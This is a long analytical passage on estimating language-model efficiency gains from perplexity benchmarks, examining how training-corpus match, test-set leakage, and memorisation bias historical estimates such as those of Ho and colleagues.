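The sample consists mostly of small models. About 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 by the 6ND rule, and Ho and colleagues put the frontier at the time of their study at 10^25, a thousand times the top of that range. An estimate from this sample is too low for the frontier if methods at the large laboratories improved faster than published ones, or if some improvements only help at large scale, as Ho and colleagues think likely. The estimate could instead be too high if the open models in the sample had training text unusually well matched to the test sets. This may be true of models trained on the Pile, which includes three copies of Wikipedia.

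Leakage of test text into training text can also affect which scores are published. Brown and colleagues withheld GPT-3's WikiText scores because the training text contained the test. If every developer had followed that rule, the worst cases of leakage would be missing from the record. But anyone who can download a model can score it, as Ho and colleagues did for some of the models in their sample. The sample therefore mixes scores that a developer judged fit to publish with scores that no developer vetted.

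Ho and colleagues added their own selection by taking only some of the models from papers with ten or more, giving priority to the lowest perplexity in each category. This biases the sample towards good results, which would distort the trend only if the bias changed over time, as it probably did. Researchers who published on Penn Treebank in 2015 were competing for the best score on that test and tuned their networks to get it. A large general model from 2022 might have a WikiText score only because somebody ran the test afterwards. Comparing a model tuned for its test with a general one would make progress in methods look slower than it was.

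Epoch AI concluded that better estimates would need "substantially more and better data". The last rows of this table suggest that the old tests are unlikely to provide it for the years since 2023.

| Period | Typical training text | Relation to the test text | Mode of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2018 | The benchmark's own training portion, from 0.9 million to 103 million tokens | Same source and formatting, different passages | Test after in-domain training |
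| 2019 (GPT-2) | 40 GB of web pages linked from Reddit | Wikipedia removed | Zero-shot |
| 2019–2022 (Megatron-LM, GPT-3, the Pile) | Mixtures of web pages, books, news and reference works, from 174 GB to over 800 GB | Wikipedia included, and repeated in GPT-3 and the Pile; Megatron-LM's developers removed the WikiText-103 test articles | Zero-shot; OpenAI omitted the Wikipedia-based tests for GPT-3 |
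| 2023–2026, open models | Filtered web crawls, up to trillions of tokens | Wikipedia present as a small component or as crawled pages | Mainly question-answering tests; WikiText scores often from outsiders |
| 2023–2026, leading closed models | Mostly undisclosed | Unknown | Rarely any score on the old tests; loss on private text from OpenAI in 2026 |
| To 2025, small experiments | WikiText-103's own training portion | Same source and formatting, different passages | Test after in-domain training |

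## Does training on text like the test set make later models look more efficient?

Training on text like the test set can make later models look either more efficient or less efficient than they are, depending on which years a researcher compares, because the match between training text and test text did not improve steadily after 2012. The match was very close while researchers trained on the benchmarks' own text, worsened when OpenAI removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's corpus, and improved again when other developers put Wikipedia back.

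### Which way the error runs

Almost everything a network learns from WikiText-103's training portion is useful on the test, so the network reaches a low loss with little text. GPT-2 trained on nearly 90 times as much text and had more parameters, but it beat such networks only narrowly. As a rough estimate, a token of WikiText helped as much on this test as dozens of tokens of web text. In-domain training makes the early models look efficient per token, so later progress looks slower than it was.

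GPT-2 was trained on almost no Wikipedia text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that only 12 of 1,000 20-word sequences from WikiText-103 also occurred in GPT-2's training text. Those 12 could come from websites that copy Wikipedia, or from public-domain pages that Wikipedia's writers copied. GPT-2 therefore looks inefficient next to earlier models trained on text like the test set, and later models look better than they should when compared with GPT-2.

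Later in 2019, Shoeybi and colleagues trained several GPT-2-type models on text that included Wikipedia. Perplexity on WikiText-103 was 19.31 with 355 million parameters and 12.76 with 2.5 billion. Interpolating between the two gives about 14.2 for a model of GPT-2's size (1.5 billion), compared with 17.48 for GPT-2. The loss is 7% lower, which on the twentieth-root curve looks like a more than fourfold gain in efficiency within a year, from nearly the same architecture. The Wikipedia text accounts for only part of this gain, since the new corpus was also four times as large as GPT-2's.

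Comparing scores on different kinds of text helps to isolate the effect of training on Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on Wikipedia articles and on pages linked from Reddit, which both models had trained on. Between the largest GPT-2 and the smallest GPT-3 they tested, the loss fell by 9.3% on Wikipedia but by only 4.8% on the Reddit-linked pages. On the twentieth-root curve, these drops correspond to seven times as much compute on Wikipedia and less than three times as much on the other pages. GPT-3's training text probably included some of the Wikipedia articles used in the test, so memorisation may have added to the effect of training on similar text.

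| Models compared on WikiText | Change in match | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain model (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) | Much worse | Too slow |
| GPT-2 (2019) and a model trained on the Pile (2021) | Better | Too fast |
| In-domain model (2018) and a model trained on the Pile (2021) | More Wikipedia text in total, but a far smaller share and no benchmark formatting | Uncertain |
| Two in-domain models | None | Unaffected |

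Penn Treebank's test text is newspaper prose, so restoring Wikipedia to the training data helps little on this benchmark. Any rebound would have to come from news articles in the newer corpora.

If these changes dominated the record, measured progress should be slow up to 2019 and fast afterwards. To look for changes of pace, Ho and colleagues fitted separate rates of progress before and after cut-off years from 2016 to 2020. The later rate was always faster, but usually only marginally. The only pronounced difference was for the cut-off at the start of 2017, two years before GPT-2. These results offer little evidence of a large dip and rebound, though the researchers warn that their data are too sparse to detect modest changes.

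### What happens when all tokens count the same

The fitted formula represents training text with a single number, D, in which a token of WikiText counts the same as a token from a web forum. Ho and colleagues generally included fine-tuning text in D. Suppose a developer trains a model on 9 billion tokens of web pages and then fine-tunes it on the 103 million tokens of WikiText-103. D rises by about 1%, which hardly changes the predicted loss, but the actual loss on WikiText is likely to fall considerably. In the formula, that fall can only appear as an effect of the model's date or as noise.

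Counting in-domain and web tokens equally also flattens the fitted curve of loss against corpus size. The in-domain models have small corpora and surprisingly low losses, while the web-trained models have huge corpora and losses that are only somewhat lower. A fit that ignores the kind of text will therefore underestimate the effect of corpus size and attribute some of the improvement from larger corpora to the models' later dates.

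In the simplified formula, inferred growth in effective compute is (g + hc)/(s + hk), where c is the change in match per year and k is the change in match per unit of log compute. The move from in-domain to web text makes both c and k negative. A negative c makes progress look slower, while a negative k makes it look faster by shrinking the slope in the denominator. The second effect could well be larger, because the kind of training text correlates more strongly with corpus size than with date. The benchmarks' own training portions are far smaller than general corpora, but some researchers kept training on WikiText long after 2019.

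In an invented example, the true slope s is 0.05 and the true yearly fall in loss g is 0.024, so effective compute grows by 0.48 per year, a halving time of 17 months. If the change of text follows compute alone, so that c is zero, and hk is −0.015, the fitted growth rate is 0.024/0.035, or 0.69 per year, a halving time of 12 months. In-domain training can therefore make methods appear to improve faster, although comparing an in-domain model directly with GPT-2 makes them appear to improve more slowly. In-domain training may also be one reason the fitted data exponent, 0.04, is so far below the 0.37 that Whitfill took from controlled experiments.

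Fitting only in-domain models would remove the problem. Ho and colleagues nearly did this by refitting their formula to the 127 non-transformer models, most of them recurrent networks. The central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, almost the same as for the full sample. But the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months (a negative halving time means that methods got worse), so the agreement may be a coincidence.

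### The Pile experiment

Gao and colleagues provide the main measurement of how much a change of corpus can alter a WikiText score. They trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, each on about 40 GB of text from a different corpus. That is about 12 billion tokens at the Pile's average of 0.29 tokens per byte.

Gao and colleagues trained one model on the Pile, one on the English part of CC-100, and one on raw Common Crawl filtered only to keep English pages. CC-100 is a more heavily filtered version of Common Crawl. Its makers scored web pages with a language model trained on Wikipedia and discarded those with very high or very low perplexity. Before training, Gao and colleagues removed test text from all three corpora with the method used for GPT-3, which looks for shared sequences of 13 words. Copied test passages are therefore unlikely to explain much of the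 difference between the models, although reworded copies could have escaped removal.

| Training text | WikiText perplexity | WikiText loss | Loss on the Pile's Wikipedia test text (bits per byte) | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 5.59 | 1.72 | 0.896 | 12.78 |
| CC-100 | 8.27 | 2.11 | 1.181 | 11.78 |
| Raw Common Crawl | 11.75 | 2.46 | 1.025 | 19.84 |

The WikiText perplexities are per GPT-2 token, which is often only part of a word, so they are not comparable with the word-level scores of GPT-2 and Megatron-LM. The choice of unit doesn't affect the conversion to compute, which uses only the ratio of two losses on the same text, because that ratio is the same per token or per word.

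Wikipedia made up 1.5% of the Pile after repetition. If the 40 GB sample kept the same proportions, it contained about 0.6 GB of Wikipedia, or roughly 100 million words, which is about the size of WikiText-103's training set. A small share of a large corpus can therefore supply as much relevant text as early models trained on WikiText-103 had.

The Pile model's advantage varied widely between tests, which would not be expected if the Pile were simply better text. Compared with the model trained on raw Common Crawl, its loss was 3% lower on ordinary web pages, 13% lower on Wikipedia and 40% lower on program code, which the Pile contains a lot of. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel, the CC-100 model had lower perplexity than the Pile model. A researcher who applied the twentieth-root curve to that score would conclude that the Pile had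 made training about half as efficient.

CC-100 did better than the raw crawl on WikiText but worse on the Pile's sample of Wikipedia articles, even though both tests are made from Wikipedia. On the same curve, CC-100's filter brought a 22-fold gain in efficiency on WikiText and a 17-fold loss on the Pile's sample. WikiText consists of long, polished articles, while the average Wikipedia document in the Pile is only about a kilobyte long. A filter that selects for fluent prose may help with the long articles but not the short documents. Gao and colleagues suspect that the filter made CC-100 less diverse, because it removed pages that were too similar to Wikipedia as well as pages that were too different. Some of the reversal could also be chance, since there was only one model per corpus.

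Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) support the general finding with a larger experiment in *Paloma*. They trained six one-billion-parameter models, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus, with the same tokenizer and settings. They removed every training document that contained a paragraph of test text. The three models trained only on filtered web crawls did worse overall on a test covering 546 kinds of text, most of which do not come from such crawls. One of these models had a perplexity of 391,171 on a set of scientific papers that still contained their typesetting code, but only 14 on a cleaned-up set from overlapping fields, so the difference came largely from formatting.

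Magnusson and colleagues also compared the models' perplexity with their accuracy on eight question-answering tests. For WikiText, the rank correlations ranged from −0.67 to 0.83, so training corpora that lowered perplexity were associated with higher accuracy on some tests and lower accuracy on others. The individual correlations are unreliable because there were only six models, but they provide no evidence that lower WikiText perplexity reflects training text that is better for every task.

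### Converting the difference to compute

Replacing CC-100 with the Pile cut the WikiText loss from 2.11 to 1.72. The equivalent increase in compute is the ratio of the losses, 1.228, raised to the power 1/s, where s is the slope of the loss curve. Ho and colleagues describe a slope of 1/20, but their published exponents imply a slope closer to 1/40. A slope of 1/10 shows the effect of a steeper curve.

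| Slope | Compute equivalent of the change of corpus | Halving time if it is removed from the 22,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 8× | 9.4 months |
| 1/20 | 60× | 12.7 months |
| 1/40 | 3,600× | 42 months |

A 22,000-fold gain over nine years would mean a halving time of about 7.5 months. Dividing by 60 to remove the effect of the corpus change leaves a gain of about 370-fold, or 8.5 halvings, one every 12.7 months. Changing the corpus can therefore have a sizable effect, though at a slope of 1/20 most of the estimated progress would remain.

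None of these halving times is a corrected estimate. They rest on a single pair of models, and if the starting point were raw Common Crawl instead of CC-100, the change to the Pile would be equivalent to 1,300 times as much compute instead of 60. The Pile also differs from CC-100 in many ways besides Wikipedia, including its books, its academic papers and its method of extracting text from web pages. Some of those differences are probably real improvements in the data.

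The subtraction also wrongly assumes that the 2014 models were trained on something like CC-100. They were trained on the benchmarks' own text. If a model trained on Penn Treebank matched its test set more closely than later models matched theirs, the correction should go in the opposite direction. Multiplying 22,000 by 60 instead of dividing gives a halving time of 5.3 months. The Pile experiment did not include a model trained on in-domain text, so it measures the size of one possible change but cannot show the direction of the net change since 2014.

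### Measuring similarity by counting words

A proper correction would need a number for how closely each corpus matches each test. A recent proposal does this by counting words, without training a model. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, use word-level unigram cross-entropy ("unigram" means that each word counts on its own, regardless of its neighbours):

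U = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of the test text, P(w) is its share of the training corpus, and the sum runs over all words in the test. U is lowest when the two texts use words in the same proportions.

Suppose a test text is 50% "the", 30% "shares" and 20% "castle". In a newspaper corpus, these words make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the text, which gives U = 1.56 bits. In a corpus of novels, they make up 50%, 5% and 45%, which gives U = 2.03 bits. The newspaper corpus is closer to the test text, mainly because the novels rarely contain "shares".

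Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes, from 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters, on four public corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. For the largest model, they compared three corpora, and U correctly predicted the order of accuracy on all eight benchmarks for which they plot the comparison. On two of the benchmarks, C4 had the lowest U and training on it gave the highest accuracy, even though the other two corpora are newer and more admired.

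Corpora differ in quality as well as vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also varied U within individual corpora. They ranked each corpus's documents by how much each raised or lowered U for seven target benchmarks, kept between 20% and 80% of them, and trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from each selection. On one corpus, average accuracy on the target benchmarks rose almost linearly, by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in U. On another, it rose by about 8 points per bit. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no consistent trend.

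An efficiency estimate based on the seven target benchmarks would show progress, since the models score higher with the same architecture and compute, but an estimate based on the other four would show little or none. Leakage accounts for only a small part of the gain. In one comparison, selecting documents raised accuracy by 4.1 points, and 3.4 of those remained after the researchers removed documents that overlapped with the benchmarks and retrained the model.

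These are accuracy scores, whereas the historical estimates use perplexity, but there is reason to expect word counts to affect perplexity too. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models during training. Three factors together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words: a word's overall frequency, its frequency after the preceding few words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. Magnusson and colleagues found that the most common 5% of a model's vocabulary accounted for about half of its total loss. A shift in the frequencies of common words could therefore noticeably change perplexity.

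But a factor that explains which words a given model predicts poorly may not explain why one model has a lower average loss than another. Michaelov and colleagues also found that predictions follow single-word frequency most closely early in training and then shift towards longer sequences, and that larger models shift further. Word counts may therefore explain the predictions of a small network from 2014 better than those of a large transformer from 2022.

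### Could a similarity measure enter the regression?

In principle, it is easy to add U to the simplified formula in place of the unmeasured match:

ln L = a − s ln C − gY + hU

If U captured the relevant differences in text, the year coefficient g would no longer include their effect. The counting needed for U takes little compute, and many of the corpora are public. For models with in-domain training, the corpus is the benchmark's own training portion. OpenWebText can stand in for GPT-2's corpus, and the Pile is available for the models trained on it. The analysis would have to exclude most leading models since 2023, because their developers have not disclosed the training text.

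Estimating h is harder. All models trained on Penn Treebank have the same U on its test set, so another fifty of them would add almost no information about similarity. The estimate depends on having many different corpora, but the corpora changed at the same time as dates, model sizes and architectures. This would make it hard to separate the effect of U from the effect of the year, which is the problem U was meant to solve.

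Researchers could instead estimate h from a controlled experiment. The six models that Magnusson and colleagues trained already have WikiText scores, and their training corpora are public, so a researcher could calculate U for each corpus and see how the loss changes with it. Six points would give only a rough estimate, which might not apply to networks a hundred times smaller. U also captures only what shows up in single words. Kim and colleagues report that U does not predict how corpora rank on tests of grammar and arithmetic, and that two corpora with the same U for their pooled target benchmarks can still produce different accuracy.

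The formatting of the old benchmarks can inflate U. The marker for unknown words makes up 4.8% of Penn Treebank's tokens. If it appears only once per 100 million tokens in a web corpus, it alone adds about 1.3 bits to U. That is more than three times the difference in U between a random selection from the FineWeb-Edu corpus and the best-matched fifth of it in the study by Kim and colleagues. Where testers undid the formatting before scoring a model, as OpenAI did for GPT-2, the researcher would have to calculate U from the restored text.

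Word counts also cannot detect leakage. WikiText's test set has about 246,000 tokens, and adding all of them to a corpus of 300 billion would change the word frequencies by less than one part in a million. U would be practically the same whether the corpus contained the entire test set or none of it.

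## How much test text leaked into training data, and what did it do to scores?

Researchers check for leakage by searching the training corpus for the test text, because word frequencies can't reveal it. They usually look for runs of n consecutive words that occur in both, after converting everything to lower case and removing punctuation so that small differences in formatting don't hide a match. OpenAI used runs of eight words to check GPT-2's training text and up to 13 for GPT-3's.

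### How researchers find copied text

Searching for short runs of matching words produces false positives. Suppose a 100-word test passage about American gun law quotes all 27 words of the Second Amendment. The passage contains 93 runs of eight words, and 20 of them lie entirely inside the quotation. If the training corpus includes a court opinion that quotes the amendment, the search will find an overlap of 22%, even if the test passage was never in the corpus. A model trained on that corpus may predict the amendment easily, but it was not trained on the passage's other 73 words.

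Searching for long runs of matching words misses some leaked text. If a website republishes a test passage with every 13th word changed, a search for 13-word matches finds nothing, but a model that memorised the altered copy could still predict most of the original.

Storing every run from a corpus of billions of words would take a lot of memory, so Radford and colleagues used a Bloom filter for GPT-2. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each run in the corpus, several formulas turn the words into positions in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a run from the test, the program computes its positions and checks whether all of those bits are 1. Every run that is in the corpus passes, but a run that isn't can also pass if other runs happen to have set all of its bits. Radford and colleagues kept the chance of this below one in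 100 million, so nearly all their false positives would have come from quotations and common phrases.

Near-duplicate search compares whole documents instead. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) measures the similarity of two documents as the number of distinct five-word runs they share, divided by the number that occur in either. MinHash estimates this fraction from a small sample of each document's runs, which avoids comparing every pair in full. This method catches copies with small changes throughout, such as two holiday adverts that differ only in their cities and dates. But it can miss a test paragraph inside a long web page, because the rest of the page makes the shared fraction small.

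Lee and colleagues therefore also searched for exact matches of at least 50 tokens, but that search can miss copies of short examples. In the One Billion Word benchmark, where 90% of the examples are shorter than 50 tokens, it flagged only 0.02% of the validation tokens as copies of training text, while the near-duplicate search flagged 4.9% of the validation examples.

### How much test text the audits found

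Radford and colleagues counted how many of the eight-word sequences in each benchmark's test set also appeared in WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, and how many appeared in the benchmark's own training set.

| Share of eight-word test runs found in | Benchmark's own training portion | WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 2.67% | 0.88% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| WikiText-103 | 9.09% | 2.42% |
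| One Billion Word | 13.19% | 3.75% |

Test text leaked into training data even before web-scale corpora. WikiText-103's own training set overlaps with its test set almost four times as much as GPT-2's training data does. One of the 60 test articles is also in the training set, and Wikipedia's editors had reused paragraphs across articles on related subjects, such as battles of the Korean War. If this overlap improved the early models' scores, it made later progress look slower.

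The WebText column also probably includes false negatives. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 have the same test articles, yet the measured overlap is a third lower for WikiText-2. WikiText-2 has more "unknown" markers, and a single marker breaks a match. Penn Treebank has even more, at 4.8% of its tokens. If they were evenly spread, about a third of its eight-word runs would contain at least one, so its measured overlap of 0.88% is probably too low as well.

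GPT-3's developers tried to prevent leakage before training. Their program searched the corpus for 13-word runs from any benchmark and deleted each match along with about 200 characters around it. It ignored runs that occurred in more than ten training documents, since most of these were legal boilerplate or well-known phrases. But a bug made the program fail on long documents such as books. The developers discovered the bug only after training, and retraining would have cost too much.

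They then searched for the remaining overlap and flagged more than half of the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks. Many of these were false alarms. In three reading-comprehension tests they flagged over 90% of the examples, but in every case the developers inspected, the corpus contained the source passage without the questions and answers. The Wikipedia-based perplexity tests that the developers dropped, however, had leaked into the training data.

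Lee and colleagues looked for overlap between the training and validation portions of four public datasets. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, 14.4% of validation examples were near-duplicates of training examples. The share was 4.6% in C4, a cleaned web crawl, and only 0.7% in a dataset of Wikipedia articles. The makers of RealNews and C4 had already tried to remove duplicates. Even so, one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4's training portion and 61 times in its validation portion.

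### What the copies did to perplexity

An overlap count measures how much test text was available during training, but not how much the model learned from it. The simplest way to estimate the effect is to remove the overlapping passages from the test and score the model again. Radford and colleagues did this for LAMBADA, the last-word prediction test. GPT-2's perplexity was about 2 points lower on passages with more than 15% overlap, but only one passage in 200 had that much. Removing every passage with any overlap raised the overall perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7. Even that small difference looks like 11% more compute on the twentieth-root curve.

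This comparison assumes that the remaining passages are as hard as the ones removed. GPT-3's developers found that this was probably not true of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. GPT-3 scored 3 percentage points lower on the clean examples than on the whole test, but the score of a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, fell by about as much. This suggests that the clean examples were harder. For most of the benchmarks, removing the flagged examples made almost no difference. The method also requires enough clean text to score, so it gave no estimate for WikiText, nearly all of which had leaked.

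Lee and colleagues applied the comparison to perplexity. They used Transformer-XL, trained on One Billion Word's training portion, and two sizes of GROVER, a model that writes news articles, trained on RealNews. The last column shows the perplexity gap between the whole set and its unique examples, converted into compute with the twentieth-root curve.

| Perplexity on | Whole validation set | Near-duplicates of training text | Unique examples | Apparent compute gain from the duplicates |
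|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 | 1.7× |
| GROVER, smaller | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 | 1.15× |
| GROVER, larger | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 | 1.34× |

Some near-duplicates are formulaic text that any model would predict well, so these gains are upper estimates of the effect of leakage. But predictability can't explain the whole difference. Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of model on C4 with and without its duplicates. The models did about equally well on unique validation text, but on validation text with copies in the original training set, the model that had seen the copies had clearly lower perplexity.

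### WikiText-103 loss at different levels of overlap

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) measured how loss changes with the amount of overlap between test and training text in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. Their model, RETRO, looks up similar passages in a database of training text while it predicts. It can copy leaked text directly, so they needed to know how much of its success came from copying.

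They cut each test set into chunks of up to 64 tokens and found the ten most similar passages in the training data for each chunk. They defined overlap as the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of those passages, divided by the chunk's length. A 64-token chunk whose longest shared run is eight tokens has an overlap of 12.5%. They then calculated the loss in bits per byte, first on the chunks with little overlap and then with more heavily overlapping chunks included.

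Borgeaud and colleagues removed the WikiText-103 test articles from their Wikipedia data, along with any training document that closely resembled a test document, but pieces of the test text remained in the training data. Loss on WikiText-103 fell as the evaluation included more chunks that overlapped with the training data. It fell for both RETRO and ordinary transformers, but faster for RETRO.

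The largest RETRO model had a perplexity of 2.22 on WikiText-103, while an ordinary transformer of about the same size had 10.65, which means RETRO's loss was 66% lower. On Wikipedia articles that editors had written or heavily revised after the team collected its data, RETRO's loss was only 6% lower. Most of the WikiText advantage probably came from text that RETRO could copy. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) reports the same behaviour for individual tokens. When five consecutive tokens matched a retrieved passage, the loss on the next token was only 6% of the loss on tokens without overlap.

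RETRO is an extreme case, and Ho and colleagues excluded models of this type from their dataset, so the ordinary transformers are a better guide to the historical record. The largest of them has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its loss was lower by 27% on WikiText-103, 24% on the new Wikipedia articles, and 25% on a set of news summaries with no known leakage. If leakage had strongly helped the larger transformers, the drop on WikiText-103 should exceed the other two by a larger margin. The leftover fragments seem to have had little effect on how these models improved with size, though this comparison can't detect a benefit that all sizes shared or predict the effect of a complete leak, such as GPT-3's.

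### When a model memorises a leaked passage

Audits of finished models can't easily distinguish passages memorised through repetition from passages that were easy to predict anyway. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by randomly varying how often each text appeared in the training data, which spread the easy texts evenly across the repetition levels. It trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, and inserted book passages, recent Wikipedia passages, benchmark questions and other texts between 0 and 256 times each.

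Hubble found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. A text that appears once in 100 billion tokens leaves a stronger trace than the same text once in 500 billion. GPT-3 made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia during 300 billion tokens of training, so each WikiText test article appeared about once per 100 billion tokens, plus any copies elsewhere on the web. That is close to the lowest frequency in the smaller Hubble corpus, although GPT-3 is over 20 times larger than the largest Hubble model. One Wikipedia article is in both the training and test portions of WikiText-103, and a model trained on that dataset processes it once every 103 million tokens, or nearly a thousand times as often. It seems plausible that a small leak in an early benchmark affected a model's score on the leaked passage more than a complete leak did in a web-scale corpus, at least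 for models of the same size.

The timing of a leak in training matters too, but the evidence conflicts on whether early or late leaks have more effect. Wei and colleagues inserted text at different stages of training in six one-billion-parameter models and found that the models could forget a text once it stopped appearing. A leak near the end of training should therefore improve a test score more than one near the beginning. *Apertus* (2025), a report on two open Swiss models, describes a possible opposite effect, in which passages from the first nine trillion tokens left a stronger trace than those from the next three trillion. The developers had trained these models with Goldfish loss, a method designed to prevent memorisation by skipping some tokens when adjusting the model, and this may have changed the pattern.

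Neither Apertus model reproduced test passages word for word, even after 128 exposures, but the exposures could still have lowered perplexity. If a model's probability for each correct token rises from 0.2 to 0.3, its perplexity on the passage falls from 5 to 3.3, yet it will still rarely reproduce the whole passage.

### Why leakage can look like a return to scale

Larger models have more capacity to store individual passages. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that earlier studies consistently found that larger models memorise more and need fewer repetitions to do it. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), models with one billion parameters memorised less than models with three billion trained under the same conditions. The smaller models so rarely reproduced passages exactly that the researchers had to use a looser measure of similarity.

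Leaked test text makes the larger of the two GROVER models look better relative to the smaller one. The larger model's loss is 18.5% lower on unique validation examples, 22.3% lower on near-duplicates, and 19.1% lower on the whole validation set. A researcher who used the whole set would slightly overestimate how much scaling up helps on new text. The overestimate is small because about 86% of the validation examples are unique. If the entire set had leaked, the measured reduction would be 22.3%.

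Like distribution match, leaked test text can inflate the estimated effect of compute, which makes progress in methods look too slow, or of publication date, which makes it look too fast. Both errors are likely because the largest models have usually also been the latest. To tell the errors apart, a researcher would need to know how much each model gained from the leaked text, as well as the overlap percentages.

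### Models with undisclosed training text

Most leading models since 2023 were trained on undisclosed corpora, so outsiders can't run any of these searches on them. They don't know how many copies of WikiText or Penn Treebank the corpora contain, how often those copies were used in training, or how late. Even if a developer says it removed the test sets, some of their text may remain. GPT-3's filter had a bug, and RETRO's filter left fragments behind.

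Outsiders can still look for signs of leakage in a model's answers. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 public models on original and reworded versions of the same benchmark questions. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. The researchers first tried this method on models given known amounts of test data, to find out how small a leak it could detect. Among the 47 public models, leakage raised scores but rarely changed their ranking.

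A stable ranking is more reassuring for someone choosing between two models than for someone measuring a trend, because leakage can change the gap between old and new models without changing their order. Suppose three successive models score 50, 60 and 80, but would have scored 50, 54 and 58 without leakage. The ranking is the same, but the measured improvement from the first model to the last is 30 points instead of 8, almost four times the true figure.

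*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast AI prices fell for a given level of capability. Zhu placed 782 models on a single capability scale using 4,605 benchmark scores, with ten benchmarks linking older models to newer ones. Six of the ten behaved differently for models released in different years, a possible sign of leakage. When he rebuilt the scale without those six, the rankings barely changed (correlation 0.998), but the estimated fall in prices was slower under all three of his methods for handling measurement error.

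| Annual fall in log price, January 2025 to July 2026 | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six flagged ones | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method chosen in advance | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Correction for measurement error | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| No correction | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

In the second row, the estimated price decline shrinks from about 53% a year to 30%. The August version of *The Price of Intelligence* gave a single difference of 0.49, which Zhu replaced with these figures in November. The new range is less conclusive because the interval for the method he chose in advance includes zero.

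When he removed the six benchmarks, the capability gains hardly changed, but the extra amount buyers appeared to pay for a given step up in capability roughly halved under the second and third methods. The gains therefore counted for less in the price index. A perplexity-based efficiency estimate is vulnerable for a similar reason. It divides a change in the loss by the slope of the loss curve, and leakage can alter both without changing which model scores best.

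Zhu's evidence that leakage caused the difference is indirect, because models from different years differ in many ways besides their exposure to the benchmarks. He would have preferred to compare models released before and after each benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten benchmarks were older than nearly every model in his data. The same problem arises with WikiText and Penn Treebank for any model trained on recent web text, since both tests were online long before that text was collected.

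## Which corrections have been applied to the historical scores?

After calculating the eight-month halving time, Ho and colleagues refitted their formula in several ways to see how much the result depended on their choices. Most of these checks concern the statistics, the scoring or the amount of training text. Only one, in an appendix to the NeurIPS version, concerns the kind of text.

### Statistical checks

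The separate constants for each benchmark remove any advantage that stays the same over the years, but not one that grows. Excluding certain models also solves only part of the problem. Ho and colleagues excluded models that look up stored passages, models that learn from another model's outputs, compressed models, and models whose architecture came from an automated search. They also excluded models with a cache, which raises the probability of words that have recently occurred in the test text, such as the name of a general in an article about a battle.

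Two of these exclusions make the scores more comparable. They remove models that look up passages, which can copy leaked text, and models with a cache, which keep learning during the test. But ordinary models that have memorised leaked passages stay in the sample.

Without the limit of three models per paper, the paper on the OPT family of models would have supplied 14. Models from the same paper usually share a training corpus, a tokenizer and a scoring method, so any quirk in these would have counted 14 times. Ho and colleagues also tried keeping all the models and estimating how strongly the formula's errors were correlated within a paper. The correlation was about 0.45, and the halving time was 8.1 months, close to the preferred estimate of 8.4. Neither method accounts for different papers using the same corpus, so ten teams that all used Penn Treebank's training text still count as ten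 independent sources.

The preferred formula of Ho and colleagues leaves out the irreducible loss. When they added it, the halving time was 8.8 months and the exponents hardly changed, so they doubt that the missing term explains why their exponents are so much lower than those from the controlled experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues. Their estimates of the term weaken this argument. They were zero for WikiText-103, 0.1 nats for Penn Treebank and slightly below zero for WikiText-2, which is impossible. The new formula was therefore almost identical to the old one and was bound to give similar exponents.

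To check the effect of tokenization, Ho and colleagues added a term proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, because a model with more tokens to choose from tends to have a higher loss. With this term, the halving time was 8.0 months, and the formula predicted left-out models exactly as well as before. They suggest the effect was small because most models tested on the same benchmark have similar vocabularies, and the separate constants already allow for differences between benchmarks. The check is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if vocabularies had varied more.

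| Halving time in months | March 2024 (95% interval) | NeurIPS 2024 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| All models kept, with correlation within papers | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) |
| Irreducible loss added | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) |
| Vocabulary term added | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) |
| Only models that learned from the benchmark's training text but not its test text | not done | 5.7 (1.7 to 12.6) |

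Within each version, the central estimates differ by less than two months. The first four rows show that the result does not depend much on these statistical choices. But all four fits use nearly the same scores and dates, so their agreement doesn't rule out confounding.

### Counting repeated text

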